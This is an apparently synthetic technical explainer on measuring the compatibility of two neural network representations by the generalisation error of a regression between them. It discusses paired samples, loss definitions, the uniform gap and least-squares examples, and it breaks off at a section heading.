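# Measuring the compatibility of two neural representations by the generalisation error of a regression between them

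## Representations, regression between them, and generalisation error

Each layer of a neural network transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and the vector of those activations is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Two networks that process the same photograph or sentence produce different vectors for it. One way to study how these vectors are related is to collect them from both networks for many inputs, fit a regression that predicts the second network's vector from the first's, and measure how far off the predictions are.

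Several measures of similarity between networks build on this idea. In *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, a paper on compressing images for computer vision, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) proposed a compatibility score based on the regression's generalisation error rather than its loss. "Generalisation error" has two established meanings in learning theory, and the score looks quite different under each.

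### Paired samples

In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a representation as a matrix. The activation vectors of a layer with D neurons on N inputs form an N × D matrix Y1, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A second network, run on the same inputs in the same order, yields another matrix Y2 with N rows, though perhaps a different number of columns. Row i of Y1 and row i of Y2 both describe input i, so they form a paired sample (y1, y2).

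The same set-up occurs outside machine learning. Neuroscientists compare brain recordings with the activations of a network that processes the same images, and cognitive scientists compare one person's representations with another's. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) survey all three fields in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* and note that studies measuring agreement between two systems typically present the same stimuli to both.

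Pairing is easy with images and a little harder with text, because language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) in different ways. For *NinaXander*, an attempt to join the first layers of one language model to the last layers of another, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) chose two models with the same tokeniser, so that position t in one matches position t in the other. Both models also have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The researchers still could not pass vectors directly from one model to the other, because training gave each model its own coordinate system and the receiving layers work with vectors in theirs.

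### Why interpretability researchers compare networks

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network, but most of its findings concern one network at a time, and whether they hold for others is an open question. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces this question to the universality hypothesis of 2020, that analogous features and circuits recur across models. (A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.) The paper also lists later evidence for the hypothesis, such as the "successor heads" that researchers have found in several model families. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that having the same function is probably the only strict requirement for two circuits to count as the same, with similar development during training as useful extra evidence.

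A map between representations lets researchers test compatibility by experiment. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took tools built on one language model, carried them through a fitted linear map and tried them on another. One tool was a refusal direction, which is the average activation vector for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this vector to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. When the researchers fitted the map on ordinary questions, the carried direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own direction. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the data for the map, this rose to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect.

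They also transferred a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews, and a direction that scores candidate answers by correctness. After they added reviews to the data for fitting the map, the transferred probe classified 89.6% of test reviews correctly, compared with 89.5% for the second model's own probe. Transferring the refusal direction saves no work, since anyone with those 32 prompts can build it directly in the second model. But it does show that the mechanism corresponds across models, as the universality hypothesis requires.

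Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, expect less transfer. They predict that results about how models process their input will carry over between architectures, but that results about reasoning in late layers mostly will not. Their evidence is that CKA, a similarity index, is high (0.875) in the layers before a model settles on its answer and low (0.274) after. They infer transferability from similarity, whereas Armstrong and colleagues attempted the transfer directly, though with simple directions, not whole reasoning circuits.

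### The regression and its three losses

To regress Y1 onto Y2, one first chooses a function class F, the set of maps that the regression may use. F might contain all rotations, or all linear maps, or all neural networks with a certain number of layers. For a map f in F and a paired sample (y1, y2), the loss is

‖f(y1) − y2‖,

the straight-line distance between the prediction and the second network's actual vector. This is the loss in the definition by de Andrade and colleagues. Many regression methods square the distance, which gives large misses more weight, but a perfect prediction scores zero either way.

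Averaging the loss over the samples used for fitting gives the training loss:

(1/N) Σ ‖f(y1) − y2‖.

The fitted map is the member of F that minimises this average. Some methods add a penalty to the average. For example, ridge regression, which Armstrong and colleagues use, is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

Ideally, one would compute the population loss, the expected value of ‖f(y1) − y2‖ over the whole distribution of inputs. In practice nobody has the whole distribution, so the usual substitute is the held-out loss, which is the fitted map's average loss over paired samples set aside before fitting.

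The training loss of a fitted map can underestimate its population loss, because fitting selects the map for its low training loss, and part of that low value may be due to chance in the sample. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the population loss, which is true for any map chosen in advance.

An example with two-dimensional features makes this concrete. Suppose that the first network's vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, with all directions equally likely, and that the second network's vectors are the same ones turned by 90 degrees. An input that the first network represents as (a, b) becomes (−b, a) in the second. Take three inputs:

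- (1, 0), which the second network represents as (0, 1)
- (0, 1), which it represents as (−1, 0)
- (0.6, 0.8), which it represents as (−0.8, 0.6)

The two networks differ on every input when compared neuron by neuron, and the distance between their paired vectors is always 1.41. But a single rotation maps one set of vectors exactly onto the other, so the networks hold the same information in different coordinates.

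Now let F be all linear maps and fit on the first input alone. The rotation has zero training loss. So does the map that sends (a, b) to (0, a), which discards the second coordinate and so differs from the rotation on the other two inputs. Ridge regression with a very small penalty would give a map close to this second one because its coefficients are smaller.

| Map | Training loss, on (1, 0) | Held-out loss, on the other two inputs | Population loss | Population loss minus training loss |
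|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: (a, b) → (−b, a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discarding b: (a, b) → (0, a) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| No change: (a, b) → (a, b) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |

The map that discards b has a loss equal to the absolute value of b on each input. The average loss over the whole circle is 2/π, or about 0.64. The held-out loss of 0.90 is higher because two samples are too few for a good estimate of that average.

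The problem with fitting a two-dimensional map to one sample also occurs at full scale. A linear map between two models with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width in *NinaXander*, has about 16.8 million coefficients. If there are at most 4,096 samples and the first model's vectors are linearly independent, some linear map fits every sample exactly. This would be true even if we replaced the second model's vectors with random numbers, so a training loss of zero is then no evidence of any relation between the two models.

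A similar rotation also occurs between real networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different random starting point. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, on one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations less accurately than always predicting their mean would. After McCann fitted one rotation on a single batch of activations, the same autoencoder came within 0.025 of the explained variance it reached on the copy it was trained on (a perfect reconstruction scores 1). However, the copies share an architecture and training data, and 70 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

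The fit is looser between different model families. Armstrong and colleagues fitted linear maps between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models, at the middle layer, using prompts from nine domains. They report the fit as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the mean vector, and negative for anything worse. Maps fitted on 600 prompts from one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on held-out prompts from the same domain. Maps fitted on prompts from all nine domains averaged 0.27 with 600 prompts and 0.47 with 5,400. As a check, they shuffled the second model's vectors so that the pairs no longer matched, and R² fell to −1.44.

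The single-domain maps had an average R² of −1.94 on the other eight domains. The lowest R² was −3.82, for a map fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and evaluated on school arithmetic problems. In both evaluations the prompts were new to the map. A population loss is defined for a particular distribution of inputs, and a held-out loss estimates it only if the held-out samples come from that distribution.

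### Two meanings of "generalisation error"

Many authors use "generalisation error" for the error on new data, which is the population loss. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) defines it as the risk on previously unseen data, and calls the difference between that risk and the error on the training set the generalisation gap. *Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (2025) writes "generalization/test error" as a single term.

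Others, including Simeone and Romano, define generalisation error as the population loss minus the training loss. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) prefer to call this difference the "generalization gap", but warn that it is sometimes called "generalization error" too. De Andrade and colleagues also define the error as a difference. They subtract a sample average from a population average and take the largest absolute difference over all maps in the function class.

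The gap equals the population loss when the training loss is zero, as it is for the map that discards b. But the map that changes nothing has the worst population loss in the table and a gap of zero, because its error is the same on the sample as on the population. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* makes the same point with an untrained neural network, whose error may be very large on both training and test data. A small gap means that the training loss is close to the population loss, but both may still be large.

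Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* that people often compute the generalisation gap as test error minus training error, although the test error only estimates the population loss. Treating the two as identical can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and shifts in the distribution. For the map that discards b, this calculation gives a gap of 0.90, while the true gap is 0.64.

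"Generalisation error" is ambiguous, so this report names each quantity separately. *Population loss* is the expected error over the whole distribution, and *held-out loss* estimates it from fresh samples. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a map's population loss and its loss on the sample. The *uniform gap* is the largest absolute generalisation gap of any map in the function class, which de Andrade and colleagues call compatibility.

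### The Lipschitz constant

How much a map can stretch distances also matters for the theory of the score. The Lipschitz constant of a map f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. Take the map that sends (a, b) to (3a, b/2). The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart, and their images are 3 apart. The points (0, 0) and (0, 1) are also 1 apart, but their images are only 0.5 apart. No pair of points moves apart by a factor of more than 3, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. If noise shifts an input by 0.1, the output of this map can shift by up to 0.3.

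Rotations preserve the distances between points, as Klabunde and colleagues note, so a rotation has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The map that discards b also has a constant of 1, although it predicts the second network far less well. The constant depends only on the map and does not measure how well the map fits Y2. To derive an upper bound on their score, De Andrade and colleagues restrict the function class to maps whose Lipschitz constant is at most a fixed value μ.

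## The compatibility score and what it measures

### Origin in image compression

In learned image compression, one network turns an image into a compact representation, and a second uses it for a task such as detecting objects. Reusing that representation for another task on the same image later could save bits. De Andrade and Bajić (2024) found in *Towards Task-Compatible Compressible Representations* that a representation learned for one task helps a second task less than the information in it would suggest.

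A likely cause is co-adaptation. The two networks train together, so the representation can end up in a form that suits the first task's network and few others. Ordinary information theory does not capture this problem, because it counts information however hard it is to extract. De Andrade and Bajić therefore turned to predictive V-information, which counts only what a chosen set V of models can extract. For a representation Y and a target Z, such as the correct labels, the definitions are

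H_V(Z | Y) = inf over h in V of E[−log h(z | y)]

I_V(Y → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | Y).

Here h(z | y) is the probability that model h gives to the correct answer z when its input is y. The penalty −log h(z | y) is large when the correct answer gets a low probability, and H_V(Z | Y) is the lowest average penalty that models in V can reach. The symbol ∅ stands for having no input. V-information is the amount by which access to Y lowers this minimum. Two representations can have equal V-information for the first task and very different amounts for the second.

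To make representations more reusable, De Andrade and Bajić added a small reward during training for those that let a simple network rebuild the original image. They tested this on street scenes, with depth estimation as the first task and image reconstruction as the second. The reward cut the number of bits needed for a given reconstruction quality by 85.2% when the image was reconstructed from the depth representation alone, and by 22.2% when the reconstruction network also had a representation of its own. Depth estimation also improved.

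De Andrade and Bajić also tried semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, as the second task. The reward saved 26.2% of the bits. Without the reward, the depth representation helped segmentation so little that a system that ignored it did almost as well. This comparison used the training images, and they suspected some overfitting, so the saving on new images may be different.

"Compatibility" in this work meant usability by a second task. De Andrade and colleagues still describe the 2024 result that way in their 2026 paper, but the score they propose there compares two representations directly, with no second task. (In image retrieval, "compatible" has another meaning: a system can search features stored by an old model using features from a new one, without reprocessing the stored images. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) and Biondi, Pernici and colleagues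 (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, use the word in this sense.)

### The definition

De Andrade and colleagues describe compatibility in words as "the measurable difficulty of learning a task that tries to match them", where "them" refers to the two representations. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

C = sup over f in F_L of | E‖f(y1) − y2‖ − (1/N) Σ ‖f(y1) − y2‖ |.

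The term with E is a map's population loss, and the term with the sum is its average loss over the N sampled pairs, so their difference is the map's generalisation gap. Because of the absolute value, a sample on which the map's loss is unusually high counts as much as one on which it is unusually low.

"Sup" is short for supremum, the smallest number that none of the gaps exceeds. If one map has the largest gap, the supremum is that gap. If there is no largest gap because the gaps approach a limit without reaching it, the supremum is that limit.

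F_L is the function class. Each map in it is a chain of L layers,

f = f_L ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ f_2 ∘ σ ∘ f_1,

which applies f_1 first and f_L last. All the layers come from one family, such as dense, convolutional, ResNet or transformer layers. Between layers, σ acts on each number separately. It might be a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or it might do nothing. A single dense layer gives the linear maps, plus an optional constant. Every layer takes in D numbers and returns D numbers, so the definition as written only covers representations of equal width.

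The formula contains no training step, and the supremum runs over every setting of the weights in F_L, good or bad. The name "compatibility" is easy to misread, because a higher C means that the representations are less compatible. In their analysis, De Andrade and colleagues accordingly treat a larger upper bound on C as a loss of compatibility.

In learning theory, a sample is ε-representative if no map's loss on the sample differs from its population loss by more than ε (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*). The score C is the smallest ε for which this holds.

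Their textbook also proves what a low value guarantees. Let the fitted map be the one with the lowest training loss, and the best map the one with the lowest population loss in the class. Then:

population loss of the fitted map

≤ training loss of the fitted map + C

≤ loss of the best map on the same sample + C

≤ population loss of the best map + 2C.

The middle inequality holds because the fitted map has the lowest loss on the sample. The other two hold because no map's gap exceeds C. So if C is 0.1, the fitted map is at most 0.2 worse than the best map in the class, which may itself be poor.

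### The reason for not using the loss

De Andrade and colleagues decided against using the regression loss as the score because two representations may contain different information, in which case no map can match them closely. If one network discards an object's colour and another keeps it, no function of the first network's features can recover the colour, so the loss stays high even with unlimited data. A measure based on the loss would give this pair a poor score for a difference that the designers may have wanted. In the image codec for which they devised the score, some channels are meant to carry information that others lack.

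Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the population loss of a fitted map into two parts. The approximation error is the population loss of the best map in the class, and the estimation error is the extra loss from choosing a map using a limited sample. Missing colour information raises the approximation error. The score bounds only the estimation error, which is at most 2C by the inequalities above.

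This is a reasonable way to define the difficulty of learning a match, if "difficulty" means how far a sample can mislead the regression. But it differs greatly from the usability that De Andrade and Bajić studied in 2024. V-information depends on the lowest penalty that any model in V can reach. If each model predicts a normal distribution of fixed width, that penalty is the squared distance between prediction and target, up to scaling and an added constant. V-information therefore rises when the best available prediction gets closer to the target. The 2026 score need not improve when that happens, and it can get worse.

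The formula also doesn't match the stated motive. De Andrade and colleagues write of the generalisation error induced by the functions "used to generate these representations", but F_L in the formula is the set of maps from one finished representation to the other. The networks that produced Y1 and Y2 affect the score only through the vectors they output. A later theorem in the paper connects the two sets of functions, assuming that the generating networks belong to families of the same kind.

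### Dependence on the sample and on every map

In the earlier example, the two networks' vectors lie on a circle and differ by a 90-degree turn. Here the function class contains only the three maps from that example. The rotation's loss is constant across inputs, as is the loss of the map that changes nothing, so neither map has a gap on any sample. The map that discards b has a population loss of 0.64, but its sample loss depends on which inputs are drawn, so this map alone determines the score.

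| Sample | Sample loss of the map that discards b | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.36 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| All three inputs | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The networks and the function class are the same in every row, and the score still varies by a factor of more than ten. It describes a particular sample as well as a pair of representations. Anyone who compares the scores of two pairs of networks should at least use the same number of inputs for both, and preferably average over many samples. (How the score behaves as the sample grows is a topic for the next section.)

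A regression fitted to all three inputs would select the rotation, which predicts the second network perfectly. The score is still 0.04 because of a map that this regression would not select.

The second row also shows the effect of the absolute value. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define a one-sided version, representativeness, which is the supremum of the population loss minus the sample loss, without an absolute value. On the sample (0, 1), representativeness is 0 because no map has a higher loss on the population than on the sample, but the compatibility score is 0.36 because one map has a lower loss on the population.

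In practice, the score can only be estimated, because it contains a population average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest estimating the one-sided version by splitting the sample in two and looking for the map whose average losses on the two halves differ most. This requires a separate search, because an ordinary regression looks for a map with a low loss, and that map may have almost the same loss on both halves. Repeating the split at random leads to Rademacher complexity, which De Andrade and colleagues use in their upper bound.

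### Maps of unlimited size

The score is easy to find with three maps, but it is usually infinite when all linear maps are allowed. On the circle, for example, one such map sends (a, b) to (0, ta), where t can be any number. For the sample (1, 0), it predicts (0, t) and the correct answer is (0, 1), so the loss is t − 1 when t is above 1. When t is large, the population loss is roughly 0.64 times the sample loss, because the average absolute value of a over the circle is 0.64. The gap between the two losses is about 36 at t = 101 and about 363 at t = 1,001. It grows without limit as t increases, so the score is infinite.

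The same thing happens with almost any data. Multiply a linear map A by a large number t, and the loss is close to t‖A y1‖, because y2 becomes negligible by comparison. The gap is then close to

t × | E‖A y1‖ − (1/N) Σ ‖A y1‖ |.

The average length of the vectors A y1 in a finite sample almost never exactly equals the population average, and any gap grows in proportion to t. Adding dense layers does not help, since one can still multiply the last layer's weights by t.

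The definition puts no limit on the weights. De Andrade and colleagues cap the Lipschitz constant at μ and the loss at B, but only for their upper bound. The cap μ alone makes the score finite if the vectors of both networks have a finite average length. However, someone has to choose μ, and a larger μ allows more maps, so it can raise the score but never lower it.

### A better match with a worse score

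The simplest function class contains only the identity, the map that returns its input unchanged. There is nothing to fit, so the score is the gap of this map.

Suppose that the second network's vectors are the first network's plus a fixed vector c, so that y2 = y1 + c. The loss is

‖y1 − (y1 + c)‖ = ‖c‖

for every input. The sample average and the population average are both ‖c‖, so the score is exactly 0 on every sample. If c = (30, 40), each prediction misses by 50, and the score is the best possible one.

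Suppose instead that y2 is y1 plus noise whose length is 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. The population loss is 0.2, which is 250 times smaller than the previous pair's. If seven inputs in a sample of ten have the longer noise, the sample loss is 0.24 and the score is 0.04. The score is 0 only if the sample contains five of each length, which has a probability of about one in four. Otherwise this pair has a worse score than the previous one, even though it matches more closely.

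The constant shift in the first pair is arguably harmless, because the two representations contain the same information and anyone could subtract c. Now replace c with noise that has a random direction and a length of exactly 50. The loss is still 50 on every input and the score is still 0, but no map can remove the difference. Ordinary noise in high dimensions comes close to having a fixed length like this. If each of 4,096 coordinates gets independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, the length of the whole noise vector typically varies by only about 1% around its average.

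The problem remains when the regression has more than one map to choose from, as it normally would. In an example with a single feature, the first network's feature is 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its population average is 2. On a sample of four inputs, the feature is 3, 3, 3 and 1, with an average of 2.5. The function class contains every multiplication by a number s between −2 and 2.

| Second network's feature | Lowest population loss in the class | Score |
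|---|---|---|
| The same as the first network's | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 times the first network's | 16 | 6 |
| 100 on every input | 96 | 1 |

When the two features are the same, multiplying by s gives a loss of |s − 1| times the feature. The population loss is 2|s − 1| and the sample loss is 2.5|s − 1|, so the gap is 0.5|s − 1|, which is largest at s = −2, where it equals 1.5. When the second feature is always 100, the loss is 100 minus s times the first feature, and the gap is 0.5|s|, which is at most 1. The constant feature therefore has a better score than a perfect copy, although the best map in the class misses 100 by 96 on average.

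In each row, multiplication by −2 has the largest gap (tied with multiplication by 2 in the last row). It is also the worst predictor in the class, and no sensible regression would return it.

The score also depends on the units of the features. If both networks' features in the example were ten times larger, every loss for the identical pair would be ten times larger, and the score would rise from 1.5 to 15, even though the relation between the features would be unchanged. R², which compares the error with the spread of the data, would stay the same for any given map. Layers often differ in the typical size of their activations, so differences in raw scores between layers partly reflect those sizes.

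The score also depends on the direction of prediction. In the middle row of the table, the regression predicts the larger feature from the smaller. No allowed map multiplies by more than 2, so the best one is still off by 16 on average, and the score is 6. In the opposite direction, multiplying by 0.1 predicts the smaller feature perfectly. But the map that multiplies by −2 now acts on larger numbers and has a gap of 10.5, so the score is worse in this direction even though a perfect map exists.

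## Training loss, held-out loss and generalisation gap compared

The training loss, the held-out loss, the fitted map's generalisation gap and the uniform gap C (the compatibility score) can rank the same pairs of networks differently. For least squares, we can calculate all four.

### Three parts of the population loss

The approximation error, which is the population loss of the best map in the class, mixes two things. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that it always includes the error of the best conceivable predictor, since the input may not fully determine the target. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) separates out this unavoidable error. The population loss of a fitted map is then the sum of

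- the loss of the best map of any kind
- the extra loss of the best map in the function class
- the estimation error, which is due to the limited sample.

Suppose that the first network has a single feature a with a standard normal distribution, and that the second network's feature is

a + (a² − 1)/2 + e,

where e is independent noise with a variance of 0.2. If the loss is the squared error, no map from a can do better than 0.2. The best linear map predicts a and misses the curved term, which has a variance of 0.5, so its loss is 0.7. A regression on a small sample might return 1.3a instead of a. That adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.79.

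More samples would shrink the 0.09. Including quadratic maps in the class would remove the 0.5, but would usually increase the estimation error because there would be more coefficients to estimate. No choice of map or sample can reduce the 0.2. The held-out loss estimates only the sum of these three terms.

### Least squares with 500 features

Let Y1 have d = 500 Gaussian features, with N = 1,000 paired samples. One coordinate of Y2 has variance 1 and equals a linear function of the features plus independent noise of variance s. For unrelated representations, the linear function is zero and s = 1. For a related pair, let the linear function account for 0.8 of the variance, so s = 0.2. All means are zero, the regression has no intercept, and the loss is squared error.

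To find the training loss, treat the N values of the target as one vector with N entries, and do the same for each feature. Least squares replaces the target vector with the nearest combination of the d feature vectors. The linear function is already such a combination, so the fit reproduces it, and only noise leaves a residual. The noise has the same expected squared length, s, in each of N perpendicular directions. The fit absorbs d of these directions and leaves N − d, so the average squared residual is

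s(N − d)/N = s(1 − d/N).

On a new input, the prediction misses the new noise, which costs s, and also suffers from errors in the coefficients. With a single feature of variance 1, the error in the slope has variance s divided by the sum of the squared feature values. This averages to s/(N − 2), slightly more than s/N, because samples with unusually small feature values do disproportionate harm. With d features, the errors in the coefficients have covariance s(Y1ᵀY1)⁻¹. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that they add s·d/(N − d − 1) to the loss, whatever the correlations between the features. The expected held-out loss is therefore

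s(1 + d/(N − d − 1)).

| Pair | Samples | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap | Training R² | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Related | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Unrelated | 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Related | 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With 1,000 samples, the unrelated pair has a training R² of 0.50 although there is nothing to learn. On new inputs, its fitted map has a loss of 2, twice that of always predicting the mean.

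A standard correction is adjusted R², which divides the total squared residual by N − d instead of N. This doubles the training losses for 1,000 samples, to 1.0 and 0.2, so adjusted R² is 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.8 for the related one. Both values are right for the population, but the related pair's held-out R² is 0.6. As Tipton (2026) explains in *Designing for Prediction*, adjusted R² estimates the share of variance that the features explain in the population, while held-out R² measures how much of that share a particular study recovers. Held-out R² could therefore miss a weaker relation. If the features explained 40% of the variance, the held-out loss with 1,000 samples would be 1.20, worse than predicting the mean. By Tipton's formula, the features must explain about half the variance for least squares to match predicting the mean with 1,000 samples, and about 5% with 10,000.

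The formulas are less special than they look. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, show that the gap

s(d/N + d/(N − d − 1))

also holds for many non-Gaussian features when d and N are both large. The relation does have to be linear. Very uneven features can make the held-out loss higher than the formula predicts, because a few extreme inputs then have a strong influence on the fit. For 100 observations and 10 predictors, Tipton found that skewed predictors increased the cost of estimating the coefficients by about a third on average, and that skewed, correlated ones nearly doubled it. Network activations with rare, very large values could have the same effect.

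For 1,000 samples, the gap in the table is three times the training loss for both pairs. The ratio is the same because both quantities are proportional to s. For a given d and N, ranking pairs by the fitted map's gap therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training loss.

De Andrade and colleagues rejected the loss because it penalises a pair when one network has information that the other lacks. But in least squares the gap has the same problem, because s, the variance that the first network's features cannot explain, raises the gap in the same proportion as the loss.

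### The guarantee from the uniform gap

The uniform gap does limit how far a training loss can mislead: by the inequalities in the previous section, the fitted map's population loss is at most its training loss plus C, and at most 2C above that of the best map in the class. To see why the guarantee involves every map, split the estimation error as *Deep learning* does:

estimation error

= (population loss − training loss of the fitted map)

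+ (training loss of the fitted map − sample loss of the best map)

+ (sample loss − population loss of the best map).

For the unrelated pair with 1,000 samples, the best map always predicts zero and has a loss of about 1 on the sample and in the population. The three terms are 1.5, −0.5 and 0, so the estimation error is 1.0.

The last term shrinks as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers, because the best map does not depend on the sample. The middle term is never positive. The ordinary law of large numbers does not cover the fitted map's own gap, because that map does depend on the sample. Replacing this gap with C solves the problem, but gives what *Deep learning* calls a "crude upper bound".

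How crude it is depends on the class of maps. C is infinite for the class of all linear maps, so we restrict the class to linear maps whose coefficient vector has length at most 1. For a single target coordinate, that length is the map's Lipschitz constant. If the features are independent and have variance 1, the least-squares solutions for both pairs have coefficient vectors of length close to 1, so the restriction hardly affects them.

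Random-matrix theory predicts that, in a sample of 1,000, the features' variance along some direction in the 500-dimensional feature space will be about (1 + √0.5)² = 2.9, although the true variance is 1. For the unrelated pair, the map that outputs an input's position along this direction has a population loss of 1 + 1 = 2 and a sample loss of about 2.9 + 1 = 3.9. The values are nearly the same for the related pair, because a direction singled out by chance has almost nothing to do with the true linear function. C is therefore at least 1.9 for both pairs.

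Searching the whole class for the largest gap raises C to about 2.5 for the unrelated pair and 2.6 for the related one. By this measure the related pair is slightly less compatible, even though its fitted map has a gap five times smaller. The guarantee is also too loose to be useful here. It bounds the related pair's population loss by 0.1 + 2.6 = 2.7, but the actual loss is 0.4, and predicting the mean would give a loss of 1.

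### What happens as the sample grows

With enough data, the training and held-out losses both approach the loss of the best map in the class, which is 1 for the unrelated pair and 0.2 for the related one. Either loss can therefore still distinguish the two pairs, but the generalisation gap cannot, because it tends to zero for both.

This holds well beyond least squares. *Deep learning* states that, for bounded losses in general, the uniform gap tends to zero exactly when the Rademacher complexity of the losses does. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random signs, and for a fixed class of bounded capacity it falls as the number of samples grows. The condition does not require Y1 and Y2 to be related.

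The gap measures how hard it is to learn a map from a given number of samples, not how similar the two representations are. In the table, the unrelated pair has a gap of 0.10 with 10,000 samples and the related pair has a gap of 0.30 with 1,000, so treating a smaller gap as a sign of similarity would favour the unrelated pair.

C also falls more slowly than the error it is meant to bound. C cannot shrink faster than 1/√N as long as some map in the class has a loss that varies between inputs, while the estimation error of least squares shrinks roughly as 1/N. For the unrelated pair, that error drops from 1.0 at 1,000 samples to 0.05 at 10,000, where C is still at least 0.5.

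The gap is useful, though, for deciding whether to collect more paired inputs. Suppose two regressions both have a held-out loss of 0.40 with 1,000 samples. One is the related pair above, with 500 features and a gap of 0.30. The other has 10 features and noise of variance 0.396, so its training loss is 0.39 and its gap is 0.01. More data would almost halve the held-out loss of the 500-feature regression but barely reduce the other's. Since the held-out losses are equal, only the gap reveals this difference.

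Another advantage of the uniform gap is that it covers all maps in the class at once, so training loss plus C remains a valid upper bound even if a researcher tries hundreds of fitting methods on the same sample and keeps the best result. A held-out loss is no longer valid if the researcher uses the held-out samples to choose among the methods.

### Estimating the losses in practice

The usual way to estimate the population loss is cross-validation. One splits the samples into, say, five parts, fits the map on four, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. In the extreme case, each test set is a single sample. For least squares, this doesn't require N separate fits. As Tipton recounts, the held-out error of sample i is exactly

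eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where eᵢ is its ordinary residual and hᵢ its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its pull on its own prediction. In the 500-feature example the average leverage is d/N = 0.5, so held-out errors are about twice the residuals and their squares about four times as large. This is how 0.50 becomes 2.00 and 0.10 becomes 0.40.

The cross-validated loss minus the training loss estimates the fitted map's generalisation gap. Patil and colleagues convert such a gap into an effective number of features, which is the number that would give least squares on Gaussian features the same gap at the same noise level and sample size. A neural network that maps Y1 to Y2 with a gap of 0.30, noise of 0.2 and 1,000 samples would have 500 effective features, regardless of how many weights it has. Because the noise level is hard to estimate, they suggest substituting the lowest prediction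 error of any available model.

#### Ridge penalties

Least squares generalises poorly as d approaches N. A model with 4,096 features and 5,000 samples would have an expected held-out loss of about 5.5s, against a training loss of 0.18s. Ridge regression reduces the held-out loss by shrinking the coefficients. For the unrelated pair with 1,000 samples, a very large penalty lowers it from 2.0 to 1.0, because the map then predicts almost zero. For the related pair, the best penalty lowers it from 0.40 to about 0.34 if the features are independent and have equal variance.

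A penalty changes the fitted map's generalisation gap but does not change C unless it also narrows the function class. Patil and colleagues make this point about Rademacher complexity, which is the same for least squares and heavily penalised ridge regression because both use the same class of linear maps.

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out which properties of a representation determine the held-out error of ridge regression. They wanted to know why very different vision networks predict recordings from the visual cortex about equally well. Their theory splits the network's activations into principal patterns across the stimuli. Pattern i has a strength λᵢ and accounts for a share Wᵢ of the size of the neural responses. After training on p stimuli, the error as a fraction of that size is

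Σ Wᵢ · κ² / ((1 − γ)(pλᵢ + κ)²).

κ and γ follow from the strengths, the penalty and p. With more training data, the error in a pattern falls faster the stronger the pattern is. A network therefore predicts well when the neural responses lie along its strong patterns. With 500 features, 1,000 training samples, a negligible penalty and a large pool of inputs, the formula gives 2.0 for the unrelated pair and 0.4 for the related one, in agreement with the table.

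The researchers tested the theory on 516 stages of 32 networks, using 60% of the stimuli for training. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely, with an R² of 0.97 for two later visual areas and 0.90 for two early ones. Trained networks predicted the recordings better than untrained ones because their patterns were better aligned with the responses. In some networks a few patterns contributed most of the error, while in others with the same overall error it was spread over many, a difference that cannot be seen from a single held-out loss. The theory is harder to apply to small data sets because, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes, calculating the shares Wᵢ requires the pattern strengths of the whole population.

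#### Normalisation and shuffled pairs

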